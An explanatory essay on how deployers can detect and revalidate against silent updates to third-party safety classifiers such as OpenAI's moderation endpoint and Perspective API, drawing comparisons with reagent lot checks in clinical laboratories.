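# Revalidating downstream safety when a provider silently updates its classifier

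## What a silent classifier update is, and how it resembles a changed laboratory test

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or images for harm, so that a product can block an item, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. Many companies (deployers) build products on a classifier that another company (the provider) runs. A silent update is a change in the classifier's behaviour that the provider does not announce to the deployer. The product starts to treat some items differently, even though the deployer's code and settings have not changed. Revalidation means testing whether the product is still safe enough to run after such a change.

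Clinical laboratories have faced a similar problem for decades. The chemicals in the test kits they buy come in batches, called reagent lots, that differ slightly from one another. A new lot can shift results even though the laboratory has changed nothing, so laboratories have routines for checking each one. Deployers can borrow much of those routines, but not all.

### One message through a product

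Suppose a deployer runs a peer-support forum, and a user writes a message that hints at self-harm. Before publishing it, the forum's software sends the text to the provider's endpoint, a web address that accepts content and returns a result. The provider's system prepares the text, runs the classifier and sends back a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which documents the company's free classifier for developers, lists thirteen categories. Three concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, a speaker's own intent to self-harm, and instructions for it. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and represents the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category.

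The forum, as the deployer, decides what to do with the score. It blocks a message whose self-harm score is above 0.80, holds it for a human reviewer if the score is above 0.40, and otherwise publishes it. The 0.40 is a threshold, the score above which the deployer acts. The user's message scores 0.46, so a reviewer reads it and can offer help.

Then the provider replaces the model. The same message now scores 0.34, although it is just as worrying as it was the day before, and the forum publishes it immediately without sending it to a reviewer. The software reports no error because it received a valid score and applied the rule correctly.

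Some deployers ignore the scores and act on the yes/no flags that OpenAI returns with them. They then depend on a cutoff that OpenAI chooses, does not publish, and can change. In the guide's example response, an image with a graphic-violence score of 0.377 gets a "false" for that category, while in the example on OpenAI's *Create moderation* reference page, a score of 0.843 gets a "true". If the same cutoff applies to both, it is somewhere between those two scores.

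### What the provider can change

The model itself is only one of the parts that can move.

- Weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Retraining or replacing the model changes them, and the scores of individual messages go up or down, often in ways nobody could have guessed from the average.
- The hidden cutoff behind a flag. If the provider raises it from 0.50 to 0.60, flags change while every score stays put. A deployer with its own threshold would notice nothing.
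- Category definitions. OpenAI's self-harm category currently includes eating disorders. A provider that moved them to a category of their own would lower the self-harm scores of many messages, and a forum that reads only the self-harm score would lose sight of them.
- Preprocessing, meaning whatever happens to the text before the model receives it. A shorter length limit, for instance, could cut off the last paragraph of a long message, which may be the one that matters.
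- Serving, the hardware and software that run the model. Changes here will usually be small, but a small change is enough for a message that sits just above the threshold.

Several of these can change together. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a new underlying model, two new categories for advice on wrongdoing, and a change in how content is scored. This update was not silent, since OpenAI announced it and gave the model a new name, but it shows what an upgrade can include. OpenAI reported a 42 percent improvement on its internal multilingual test and better results in 98 percent of the 40 languages it tried. The new model therefore did no better in about one language, and the average improvement would have been of little use to a deployer whose users write in that language.

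A developer then ran one text through the old and new models and posted the scores under the forum version of the announcement, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. One text is little evidence of how common such large changes are. But because two nearly equal scores moved in opposite directions, no single correction applied to all categories could have restored the old behaviour.

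### OpenAI's upgrade policy, aliases and pinned versions

In a note in its guide, OpenAI says it plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind the endpoint and warns that custom policies relying on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Deployers are responsible for that recalibration. The note includes no schedule and no promise to notify anyone when recalibration is needed.

OpenAI had been more reassuring in 2024, when it began to calibrate its scores so that about 40 percent of items scoring 0.40 should violate the policy. It expected this to make scores "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", and wrote on the developer forum that thresholds set on one model should work "very similarly" on the next. Calibration does help, but it applies to groups of items, so the score of an individual message can still change a lot between models.

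Suppose 46 of 100 messages are harmful. The old classifier gives all 100 a score of 0.46. The new one gives 50 messages a score of 0.80, and 40 of those are harmful; it gives the other 50 a score of 0.12, and 6 of those are harmful. Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated, and the new one is clearly better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. But with the threshold at 0.40, the old classifier sent all 100 messages to review, and the new one sends only 50. Reviewers no longer see six of the harmful messages, so recall, the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, has dropped from 100 percent to 87 percent. The deployer could accept that in return for half the reviewing work, or it could lower the threshold, but it has to know about the update to make either choice.

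A deployer's exposure to silent updates depends partly on the model name it puts in its requests. An alias is a name that always points to the provider's current model, and a pinned version is a name meant to denote one fixed model. OpenAI's current alias is `omni-moderation-latest`. On 1 December 2026, the *Moderations* page in OpenAI's API reference listed four accepted names, and only `omni-moderation-2024-09-26` included a date. According to OpenAI's *omni-moderation* model page, the alias pointed to that version in May 2026. The alias therefore appears not to have moved since its launch, and a deployer that switched to the dated name today would probably see no difference until the alias moves.

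Pinning a dated version is worthwhile, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI describes its dated versions as a way to keep "performance and behavior" consistent, but a deployer cannot check from outside whether preprocessing and serving stay fixed along with the model. Pinned versions are also eventually retired. As of November 2026, OpenAI had announced no retirement date for the omni-moderation models, and its policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models. That policy does not cover changes in which an alias starts to point to a newer version.

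A model's name can also be misleading. OpenAI's *text-moderation* page shows that the previous generation's two names, `text-moderation-latest` and `text-moderation-stable`, were both aliases for `text-moderation-007`. In the forum thread *Moderation Model Changed*, a developer quotes a notice from OpenAI that the "latest" model would change the next day and that the "stable" one would not be changing "at this time". OpenAI shut down all three names on 27 October 2025, six months after the deprecation notice recorded on its *Deprecations* page. The API reference still listed "latest" and "stable" more than a year later, so a name's presence there is poor evidence that it works.

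A deployer also cannot count on the response to show the version. Each response has a field for the model that produced the result, but in OpenAI's example the field repeats the alias. Published performance figures help even less. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives 0.841 for self-harm and 0.673 for self-harm instructions, on a measure that summarises performance over all possible thresholds. These measurements date from the 2024 release and do not include the figure a forum needs, which is recall on its own messages at a threshold of 0.40.

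### Classifier change and input drift

Even a visible change in results may not come from the provider. Suppose the forum normally holds 2.0 percent of messages for review, and one week the share falls to 1.5 percent. This could be classifier change, where the same input now gets a different result, or input drift, where the inputs themselves have changed. For example, a troubled group of users may have left, or younger users may have brought slang that the classifier handles badly.

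A classifier change and input drift would look the same on a dashboard, but they call for different work. After a classifier change, the deployer has to test the new behaviour and may have to move its threshold. If the inputs have drifted, the classifier is unchanged, and the deployer has to check whether it still suits what people write. Resending an old message helps to tell the two apart. If a stored text that used to score 0.46 now scores 0.34, a change in what users write cannot be the reason. A change in how the deployer's own software prepares the text still could be, so the deployer needs to rule that out before blaming the provider.

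### The laboratory counterpart

A blood test for infection works much like the classifier that processes the forum message. The sample reacts with the chemicals in the kit, an instrument measures the strength of the reaction, and the laboratory compares that measurement with a cutoff to report positive or negative.

| Clinical laboratory | Product with a safety classifier | Role in both |
|---|---|---|
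| Test kit | Classifier | Turns an input into a number |
| Reagent lot | Version of the classifier | The part that changes between one day and the next |
| Patient sample | User content | The input |
| Signal | Category score | The number |
| Cutoff | Threshold | Turns the number into a decision |
| Manufacturer | Provider | Makes the change |
| Laboratory | Deployer | Answers for the result |

Luo, Pehrsson and colleagues (2023), in *Lot-to-Lot Variance in Immunoassays*, attribute differences between lots to fluctuating quality in critical raw materials and deviations in manufacturing. Versions of a classifier can similarly differ because the provider retrained the weights or altered the preprocessing.

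Infection tests are closer to classifiers than glucose tests are. A glucose test measures how much sugar is in the blood, and the doctor uses the number itself, so a shift of 5 percent affects every patient a little. Meena (2025) explains in *Infectious Serology in Total Laboratory Automation* that the signal in an infection test reflects how strongly antibodies bind to the material in the kit, not how many antibodies there are, and that the laboratory reports it as a ratio to the cutoff. A harm score likewise doesn't measure the amount of harm. For both infection tests and classifiers, a shift changes the outcome only for items near the cutoff. A laboratory would report that the forum message went from 1.15 to 0.85 times the cutoff, or from weakly positive to negative.

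Laboratories call the range just below a test's cutoff the grey zone. *The “Grey Zone” in Blood Donor Screening* defines it as signals up to 10 percent below the cutoff, where the test is formally negative but the staff have reason to doubt it. The paper cites an Indian study of over 23,000 donors in which 0.41 percent fell into this zone, and about a fifth of those were positive on repeat testing. A deployer could similarly send scores just under the threshold to a reviewer. For the forum, a 10 percent zone would run from 0.36 to 0.40, so the message at 0.34 would still have been missed.

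Such shifts matter more when more items score near the cutoff. Meena notes that manufacturers design infection tests to push positives and negatives as far apart as they can, so that few samples fall close to the cutoff. But a wide gap doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Accuracy of Eight Commercial Assays*, a comparison of measles tests, the methods with the widest and narrowest gaps between average positive and negative signals were both among the least accurate. A deployer that picks its own threshold has even less assurance, since it may have set the threshold where its messages' scores are most concentrated.

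Test results often shift between lots. In *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 88 lot changes in tests for hepatitis B, hepatitis C, syphilis and HIV at one Chinese hospital. They measured each shift in standard deviations, the usual scatter of repeated results on the same control material. The average moved by more than one standard deviation in 57 of the 88 cases, and by more than three in 22. Wang and colleagues nonetheless think lot changes are highly unlikely to have much effect on the tests' ability to detect infections. They may be right, but the study cannot settle this because its data come only from control materials, not patients. A deployer likewise needs to test for wrong decisions separately from shifts in a classifier's scores.

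### Where the comparison fails

A reagent lot has a number printed on it. In *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, laboratory staff noticed in November 2017 that several patients' results on a kidney test did not fit their symptoms, and found that someone had switched to a new lot by accident. Putting one component of the new lot into the old one made hardly any difference, so they concluded that the other component had caused the problem. A deployer using an alias has no lot number to check and no components to swap. It also has a harder time finding out whether others see the same thing, which laboratories do through organised proficiency testing. The deployer therefore has to check regularly for its own evidence of a change.

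The old lot usually remains available for a while, too. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* describes the normal routine, in which the laboratory runs patient samples with both lots and accepts the new one if, among other things, the results differ by less than 10 percent. With an alias, the old version of the classifier may be gone before the deployer suspects a change. Unless a pinned version survives, the deployer will have only the old results it saved beforehand. The deployer can also host a reference classifier, kept frozen for comparison, but it will make different mistakes from the provider's.

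The deployer has one advantage over a laboratory here, because a stored message stays identical however often it is sent, and OpenAI charges nothing for the call. Blood samples run out and deteriorate, and manufactured substitutes may lack commutability, which means responding to a change as real samples do.

The right answer is harder to establish for a classifier than for a laboratory test. For many analytes, the substances that laboratories measure, a more exact procedure called a reference method can establish it. *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process* treats target values from such methods as the ideal. For infection tests, Meena finds international standards for only a few, such as rubella and hepatitis B. Still, whether a patient has a virus is a fact that further tests can often establish, whereas whether a message is harmful depends on whose definition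 applies. OpenAI classes hateful content about chess players as harassment, because they are not a protected group, and its self-harm category includes content that merely "depicts" acts of self-harm. A memoir of recovery might do that, and a forum for people in recovery might want to publish it. If the provider revises a definition, the classifier can become more accurate by the provider's standard and less accurate by the deployer's. The deployer needs its own written definition and labels from people who apply it, and those people will probably disagree over some messages.

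Finally, people who want to post forbidden content can adapt to the classifier by trying one wording after another until something gets through, and they can share what worked. Viruses mutate, and Meena mentions kits that miss variants circulating in a region, but a patient's sample does not change because the laboratory has switched lots. If an update creates a weakness, the messages that exploit it may arrive only in the following weeks. A test on last month's messages would then understate the damage, and the classifier change would have caused input drift. For the same reason, the deployer has to keep its test items private and continue collecting new ones after an updated classifier has passed.

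## Evidence that classifiers change without notice

Researchers have mostly detected changes in classifiers by sending a service the same inputs some months apart and comparing the results. Among safety classifiers, the best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service for scoring the toxicity of comments that Google subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. The evidence on OpenAI's moderation endpoint is more limited but more reassuring. It includes one confirmed fault in 2023 and weekly checks through the summer of 2025 that found almost no change.

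### Fixed datasets scored twice

*Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic attempt to measure such changes, though it did not concern safety. The researchers ran twelve labelled datasets through commercial services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. The datasets covered three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, reading emotion from a face, and recognising spoken words. Each task had four datasets and three services, making 36 dataset-service pairs in total. Because the data stayed the same, the researchers attributed any change in accuracy to the service.

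Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 pairs. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but the accuracy of Google's speech service changed by more than 20 points on one set of spoken digits. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on another set, partly because the newer model more often mistook "four" for "five". Amazon's sentiment service improved on three datasets and got worse on the fourth, a set of film reviews.

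Two snapshots a year apart can't show how many updates took place in between. Overall accuracy can also hide the change that matters most for safety, a rise in missed harmful messages. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 100 are harmful. The old classifier misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 40 harmless messages, while the new one misses 30 and wrongly flags 20. Both make 50 mistakes, so accuracy stays at 95 percent, but recall falls from 90 percent to 70 percent.

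Two years later, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) reported the same kind of test on Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web text that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic language. Its creators had split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored both with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the collection in February 2023, the number of prompts above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent (the paper's text gives 49). Only 232 prompts moved from below the threshold to above it.

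The shift was even larger among the highest scores. About 25,000 full sentences had originally scored 0.75 or more, but only 5,228 did in 2023. A product that blocked comments at that threshold would have let most of this material through after the change, even though its own code was the same.

These figures probably overstate the change an ordinary deployer would have seen. The dataset included equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the score range, even though very toxic sentences are rare on the web. The top quarter would therefore have contained many sentences that the old model had scored too high, and almost any new model would have scored those lower. The rescoring also doesn't show which version was right. Some of the 10,000 or so prompts that stopped counting as toxic may never have been toxic.

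A second comparison better indicates when Perspective changed. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had been running for about six months and stored a toxicity result for each model when it was added. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of its 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which produced 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Results for the most recently added models did not change, so Perspective had probably changed at least once during those six months. The team also rescored outputs from a toxicity-reduction method that other researchers had published only months earlier. Its worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. Jigsaw had a mailing list for changes but had told users it could not notify them of every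 model update.

### What depended on Perspective, and its closure

Many researchers and news publishers relied on these scores. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Eighteen were critiques and 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers. The other 140 used its scores to study online discussion, filter training data or grade language models, so a silent update could have altered their findings. News publishers, including the New York Times, had built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

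Hartmann and colleagues write that Jigsaw retrained the model silently, with no pinned versions and no changelog. They also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its documentation. Their paper is an argument about how research should be organised, and they rely on Pozzobon and colleagues for measurements of how far the scores moved rather than adding their own. They warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors, since Jigsaw published far more about its model than most providers do, so outsiders could find more faults in it.

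Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives advance notice that Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026 and rules out direct help with migration. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the comparisons above, and a deployer that moves to another classifier will have only its saved Perspective scores to compare with the new one's. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will allow some comparison with Perspective's late behaviour, but its earlier versions are already unavailable.

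### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Hartmann and colleagues fear that OpenAI's endpoint could recreate the same dependence through its alias, but they overlook the date-stamped name that OpenAI also accepts. Most of what is known about how the endpoint behaves comes from one incident and one monitoring project.

In September 2023, OpenAI's moderation endpoint returned wrong scores for most of a day or longer. According to the status notices *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023), the company fixed the fault by reverting to "a previous working version" of the service. This suggests that a newer version had caused it, though OpenAI did not say so. The notices also omitted which categories were wrong and whether the scores were too high or too low, so deployers could not tell from them whether harmful messages had got through or harmless ones had been blocked.

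Even the duration is uncertain, because the timestamps conflict. OpenAI posted its first notice at 03:30 Pacific time on 19 September but gave the start of the problem as "around 3pm" the same day, more than eleven hours later. It announced the return to the earlier version at 10:56 the next morning. The fault lasted about 20 hours if it began at 3 pm, or about 32 if the writer meant 3 am. Either way, a deployer that checked the endpoint once a week could have missed it.

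The main evidence of stability comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), which describes AI Watchman, a system they built to track what AI companies filter. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, fixed each page's revision so that its text could not change, and sent the pages to `omni-moderation-latest` roughly every week. A full run had 3,774 entries, apparently because a page counted once for each topic it belonged to. The endpoint flagged 90 entries in seven of the nine full runs between 27 June and 1 September 2025, and 89 in the other two. Dai and colleagues conclude that the endpoint stays constant between public updates.

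Yet the same paper lists 92 pages on which the endpoint gave inconsistent results. Dai and colleagues do not explain this count, but it most likely includes results from OpenAI's previous, text-only model, which they date to July 2024, and so reflects the upgrade that OpenAI announced that year. The older model flagged only 12 entries, while the newer one flagged 90. If each flagged entry was a different page, the two models disagreed on between 78 and 102 pages, a range that includes 92. The summer runs alone could have produced so many inconsistent pages only if the endpoint had kept flagging different pages while the total stayed the same.

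The older model also showed a small sign of stability. To put a date on its results, the researchers sent it texts whose outputs they had recorded in earlier work, and the new outputs matched. The alias `text-moderation-latest` therefore seems to have behaved the same way at two points about a year apart.

The lack of change in flags over the summer is limited evidence that the classifier's scores were stable. Dai and colleagues report flags, so a score could have changed a lot without affecting their results if it stayed on the same side of OpenAI's hidden cutoff. Their results might not have shown the fall from 0.46 to 0.34 that kept the forum's message from reaching a reviewer. Encyclopedia articles also differ from forum messages. The endpoint flagged violence in 81.5 percent of flagged cases, including descriptions of police dramas, and the articles would have contained few first-person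 messages about self-harm.

### Language models under fixed names

Deployers have more reason to worry if they use a general language model as their safety classifier, giving it a written policy and asking whether a message breaks it. AI Watchman also asked chat models to repeat each Wikipedia page, and their refusal rates did change. Between mid-August and early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 0.77 to 1.17 percent. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent in two weeks, while the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. OpenAI had announced neither change.

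Some of the striking percentages rest on very few pages. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent because of two articles. For about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals, the stated reason was the length of the text, so the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of what OpenAI's policy allowed.

Another problem is that a language model can, by chance, answer the same request differently each time. To examine this, Dai and colleagues sent four of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

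| Wikipedia page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 repeats for "Abortion", the model avoided the task without openly refusing. If the true refusal rate for the third page is 75 percent, two single requests to an unchanged model will give different outcomes 37.5 percent of the time. A deployer that tested the page once before and once after a suspected update could therefore easily report a change that never happened. Dai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion probably did increase, but they made all their repeats after the apparent change, so they had no equally precise earlier figure.

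*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) used far more repetition, with 248,400 calls over 13 months. Language models from five providers read a startup pitch and decided how much to invest. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Because this is a pinned version, its behaviour should be relatively stable.

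Its pattern of bias had changed nonetheless. Across 5,400 calls on each date, with identical prompts, the advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026, and the advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Facchini tested nine such effects together and got p = 0.005, meaning that differences this large would occur about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. No single effect passed a stricter test that corrected for the nine comparisons and the use of only 36 names. A repeat five weeks later found no detectable difference from September 2026.

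This is fairly good evidence that a dated name does not guarantee constant behaviour, but it has gaps. The 2025 data do not include which model produced each response. Facchini reran each model only once after September 2026, too few times to establish how much results normally vary between runs, and chose the hypotheses after collecting the data for both years. It is also impossible to tell from the outputs whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced the model itself. Because these were language models set to answer with some randomness, the result is weak evidence about how steady a pinned moderation model would be.

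### What providers promise

Facchini also read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. The stated notice periods for retiring a generally available language model ranged from none to six months.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
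| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with the outcome, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. A deployer that has pinned OpenAI's moderation model should therefore not count on the full six months to test a replacement. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or required the provider to announce changes. Facchini did the classification alone, with help from a language model. The study covered only public documents, so large customers may have negotiated better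 terms.

The documents also describe changes that are harder for a customer to notice than a retirement. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can change the same model's output. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but customers could not see it in the responses. The case closest to a safety classifier update is Anthropic's redeployment of Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, when it put a new safety filter in front of the model without changing the model's weights. Anthropic documented the change, but a customer who tracked only the main model's version would have had no reason to look for it.

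Microsoft sells safety classifiers directly. In *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, it promises to "continuously improve the technology" through research and customer feedback. Entries from spring 2024 in its release notes, *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, announce features such as a tool for detecting attempts to manipulate a model. *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* covers billing and migration from an older product, but not how Microsoft updates its classifiers or whether customers can pin a version.

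In *Updates to content filtering?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Donoher (2025) described a prompt for processing incident reports that set off the self-harm filter about 60 percent of the time in July. By mid-August it passed consistently, with the same wording, model and settings. Donoher did not say how many times the prompt was sent, but if the filter still blocked it 60 percent of the time, even five passes in a row would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so something had probably changed. A volunteer moderator, who was not speaking for Microsoft, replied that the company has no public changelog for the filter and does not announce every update.

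In January 2026, LG Electronics employee Lee (2026) similarly reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* that Azure's filter used to block certain Korean messages as high-severity violence but now rated them low. One message only asked for the latest technology news, so any change in its rating may well have been an improvement. Microsoft's staff recommended filter settings and closed the case without confirming that the classifier had changed.

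### How often classifiers change

There is no reliable estimate of how often silent updates happen. The closest is Chen and colleagues' finding that a third of pairs changed noticeably within a year, but it is five years old and comes from speech, sentiment and face recognition. Perspective changed at least once between 2020 and early 2023. OpenAI's endpoint had the 2023 fault, and OpenAI announced a new model for it in 2024.

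AI Watchman's full runs showed no apparent classifier change in the summer of 2025, but they covered only 66 days. If OpenAI changed its classifier four times a year at random moments, a period that short would still have a 48 percent chance of containing no change. The runs make weekly changes large enough to alter many flags very unlikely, but they are compatible with quarterly changes.

Public reports are also a biased sample. Donoher and Lee posted because their results had changed, and customers whose filters stayed the same had no reason to write. Counting these reports would therefore exaggerate how common changes are. But users complain when harmless messages are blocked, so deployers are more likely to notice those errors than harmful messages getting through. Updates that let more harmful messages through are the most dangerous, and they may be reported least.

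No published study appears to have tracked the scores of several commercial safety classifiers at short intervals for a year or more. Nor has anyone measured how often an update lowers recall on harmful messages at the thresholds deployers use. That would require human-labelled texts as well as repeated scoring. It is also unknown whether pinned moderation models remain unchanged. Facchini's result gives some reason to doubt that they do, but testing this directly would require sending the same texts to a pinned model for many months and recording the scores as well as the flags.

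## Set the baseline and the acceptance limits before anything changes

Most of the preparation for revalidation has to happen before an update. Afterward, the old classifier may be gone, and it is hard to judge fairly how many extra missed messages are too many once the number is known and everyone wants to keep the product running. The deployer finds out where it depends on the classifier, pins a version if it can, records how that version behaves, and writes down how much worse a new version can be and still be accepted.

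### List every use of the classifier

The obvious use is the rule that blocks a message or holds it for review. Other uses are easier to forget, often because someone added them later and built them on stored results. Suppose the forum's team searches its code and finds five.

| Use (illustration) | What the software reads | What it does | What it does if no score arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New posts | Self-harm score | Holds above 0.40, blocks above 0.80 | Publishes the post |
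| Image uploads | Yes/no flag | Blocks the image | Holds the image |
| Chatbot replies | Yes/no flag | Shows a helpline number instead | Shows the reply |
| Account suspension | Flags in the past 30 days | Suspends the user after five | Counts no flag |
| Weekly email digest | Self-harm score | Leaves out posts above 0.20 | Includes the post |

The suspension rule shows why the list matters. Suppose a user writes 100 harmless posts a month and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them. If the errors are independent, the user has about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching the five flags that trigger a suspension. If an update raises the error rate to 1.5 percent, that chance rises to 1.8 percent, so a 50 percent increase in wrongful flags leads to about five times as many wrongful suspensions.

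The last column needs as much care as the others. OpenAI can return moderation scores with a chatbot's reply, but its guide warns that an error may arrive instead of the scores. An image sent without text scores 0 in text-only categories, such as harassment, so a zero may mean that the classifier did not assess the image for that category. If the reply appears on screen as it is generated, the scores arrive only after it is complete, when the user may already have read it.

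### Pin a version where one exists

For OpenAI's endpoint, pinning means replacing the alias with the dated name. Elsewhere, a deployer must first find out what the version number refers to. AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* describes a command that saves a snapshot of a guardrail once the customer is satisfied with its configuration. Saving the configuration may not freeze the underlying classifier, so a deployer should ask AWS about that separately. According to the volunteer who answered Donoher, pinning Microsoft's API version does not pin its content filter, because the company can tune the classifiers without changing the API version.

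A pinned version is eventually retired. Microsoft's *Model lifecycle*, which covers language-analysis models, not safety classifiers, says the service stops accepting requests for a version after its retirement date. If the forum missed such a date, it would get errors instead of scores and, by the first row of the table, publish every post unchecked. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, and its list of models has an optional `shutdown_date` field that a script can check every day.

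A pin also does not cover the hardware and software that serve the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse although its interface had not changed. Routing errors alone affected up to 16 percent of requests. Claude is a language model, not a moderation classifier, but requests to a pinned classifier also have to be routed.

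Pinning a classifier means missing improvements. A deployer that stayed on OpenAI's older text-only model after the 2024 upgrade went without image moderation and the two new categories. A pinned classifier can also miss more harmful messages as users' language changes. Suppose it catches 950 of every 1,000 harmful messages, and then users adopt a new code word that appears in 100 of them. If it catches only 40 of those 100 and still catches 95 percent of the other 900, its recall falls to 89.5 percent. A deployer should therefore set a review date for every pin and test new versions as they come out, even if it doesn't plan to switch soon.

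### Record how the present version behaves

A useful log lets someone reconstruct a decision months later. For each call, the forum could store:

- the scores for all categories, including those it does not use today, and the flags
- the model name it requested and the name that came back
- the request identifier, which OpenAI includes in each response and which its support staff would need
- the region or server address, since a provider may update one region before another
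- the time, in a single time zone
- a fingerprint of the exact text sent, meaning a short code computed from it, so that the forum can later confirm that two inputs were identical
- the version of its own software, the threshold in force and the action taken.

A change in the returned model name is good evidence of an update, but a name that only repeats the alias can stay the same when the model changes. At 200 bytes a call, a product with a million messages a day would need about 73 gigabytes of storage a year, so space is seldom a reason to keep only the flags. Privacy is a better reason to limit what is stored, because messages about self-harm are sensitive. The forum can keep scores for every message and store the text of only a small, access-controlled set.

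To set the baseline, the forum sends the stored messages to the current classifier and saves the results, then repeats this on several days to learn how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. If a message scores between 0.458 and 0.462 on five different days, a later score of 0.34 is clearly unusual. If its score already varies between 0.33 and 0.47, whether it crosses the forum's threshold is almost random. For messages with human labels, the forum should also save recall and the false-positive rate at its own thresholds, separately for each category and language.

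A baseline run can use provider capacity that live traffic needs. OpenAI limits customers in its first paid tier to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a minute. Scoring 10,000 messages of 50 tokens each would take at least 50 minutes at that rate, even with no other traffic.

### The laboratory rules

US law requires laboratories to do this kind of work in advance. The federal rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* apply to all but the simplest tests. Under section 493.1253, before a laboratory reports any patient's result from a new test, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can report. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. If the laboratory has modified the test, or the manufacturer supplies no performance figures, the laboratory must establish its own, including the test's sensitivity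 and which substances interfere with it.

A deployer that sets its own threshold is much like a laboratory that has modified a test. The forum has no published recall figure to confirm at 0.40, so it has to measure recall at that threshold itself.

Sections 493.1255 and 493.1256 cover tests already in use. A laboratory normally runs control materials, samples with known expected results, on each day of patient testing. After a complete change of reagents, it must run them again before it resumes testing, and the results must meet its written criteria before it reports anything to patients. It must also recheck the calibration unless it can show that changing lots affects neither the range it reports nor its control values. For certain reagents, such as many antisera, it must check every lot and shipment for both positive and negative reactions. The laboratory largely sets the numerical criteria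 itself, within the manufacturer's instructions.

ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for medical laboratories, has a broader rule on lots. According to the *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, clause 6.6.3 requires a laboratory to verify each new lot or shipment before using it, or before releasing results, "as appropriate". LabMed's *A New International Standard* explains that such qualifiers let a laboratory depart from a requirement if it can justify doing so. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 15189:2022 Working Document* (2023), an assessor's checklist, notes that results on control materials can serve as evidence but patient samples are preferable, because control materials may lack commutability.

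A deployer with a pinned version can follow the rule as written and test the new version before using it. With an alias, the deployer can only hold the results until the check is complete. A small forum might manage that for an hour, but a product with a million messages a day would have about 42,000 waiting after an hour.

The comparison with lots also understates how much a new classifier is likely to differ, because a provider usually releases a new model to change its behavior, while a manufacturer wants a new lot to behave exactly like the old one. Clause 7.3.2 is therefore a better guide than the rule on lots. It requires a laboratory to repeat its verification "to the extent necessary" when the issuing body revises a method. A deployer should assume that a new model needs a full test, and do less only if it has evidence that little has changed.

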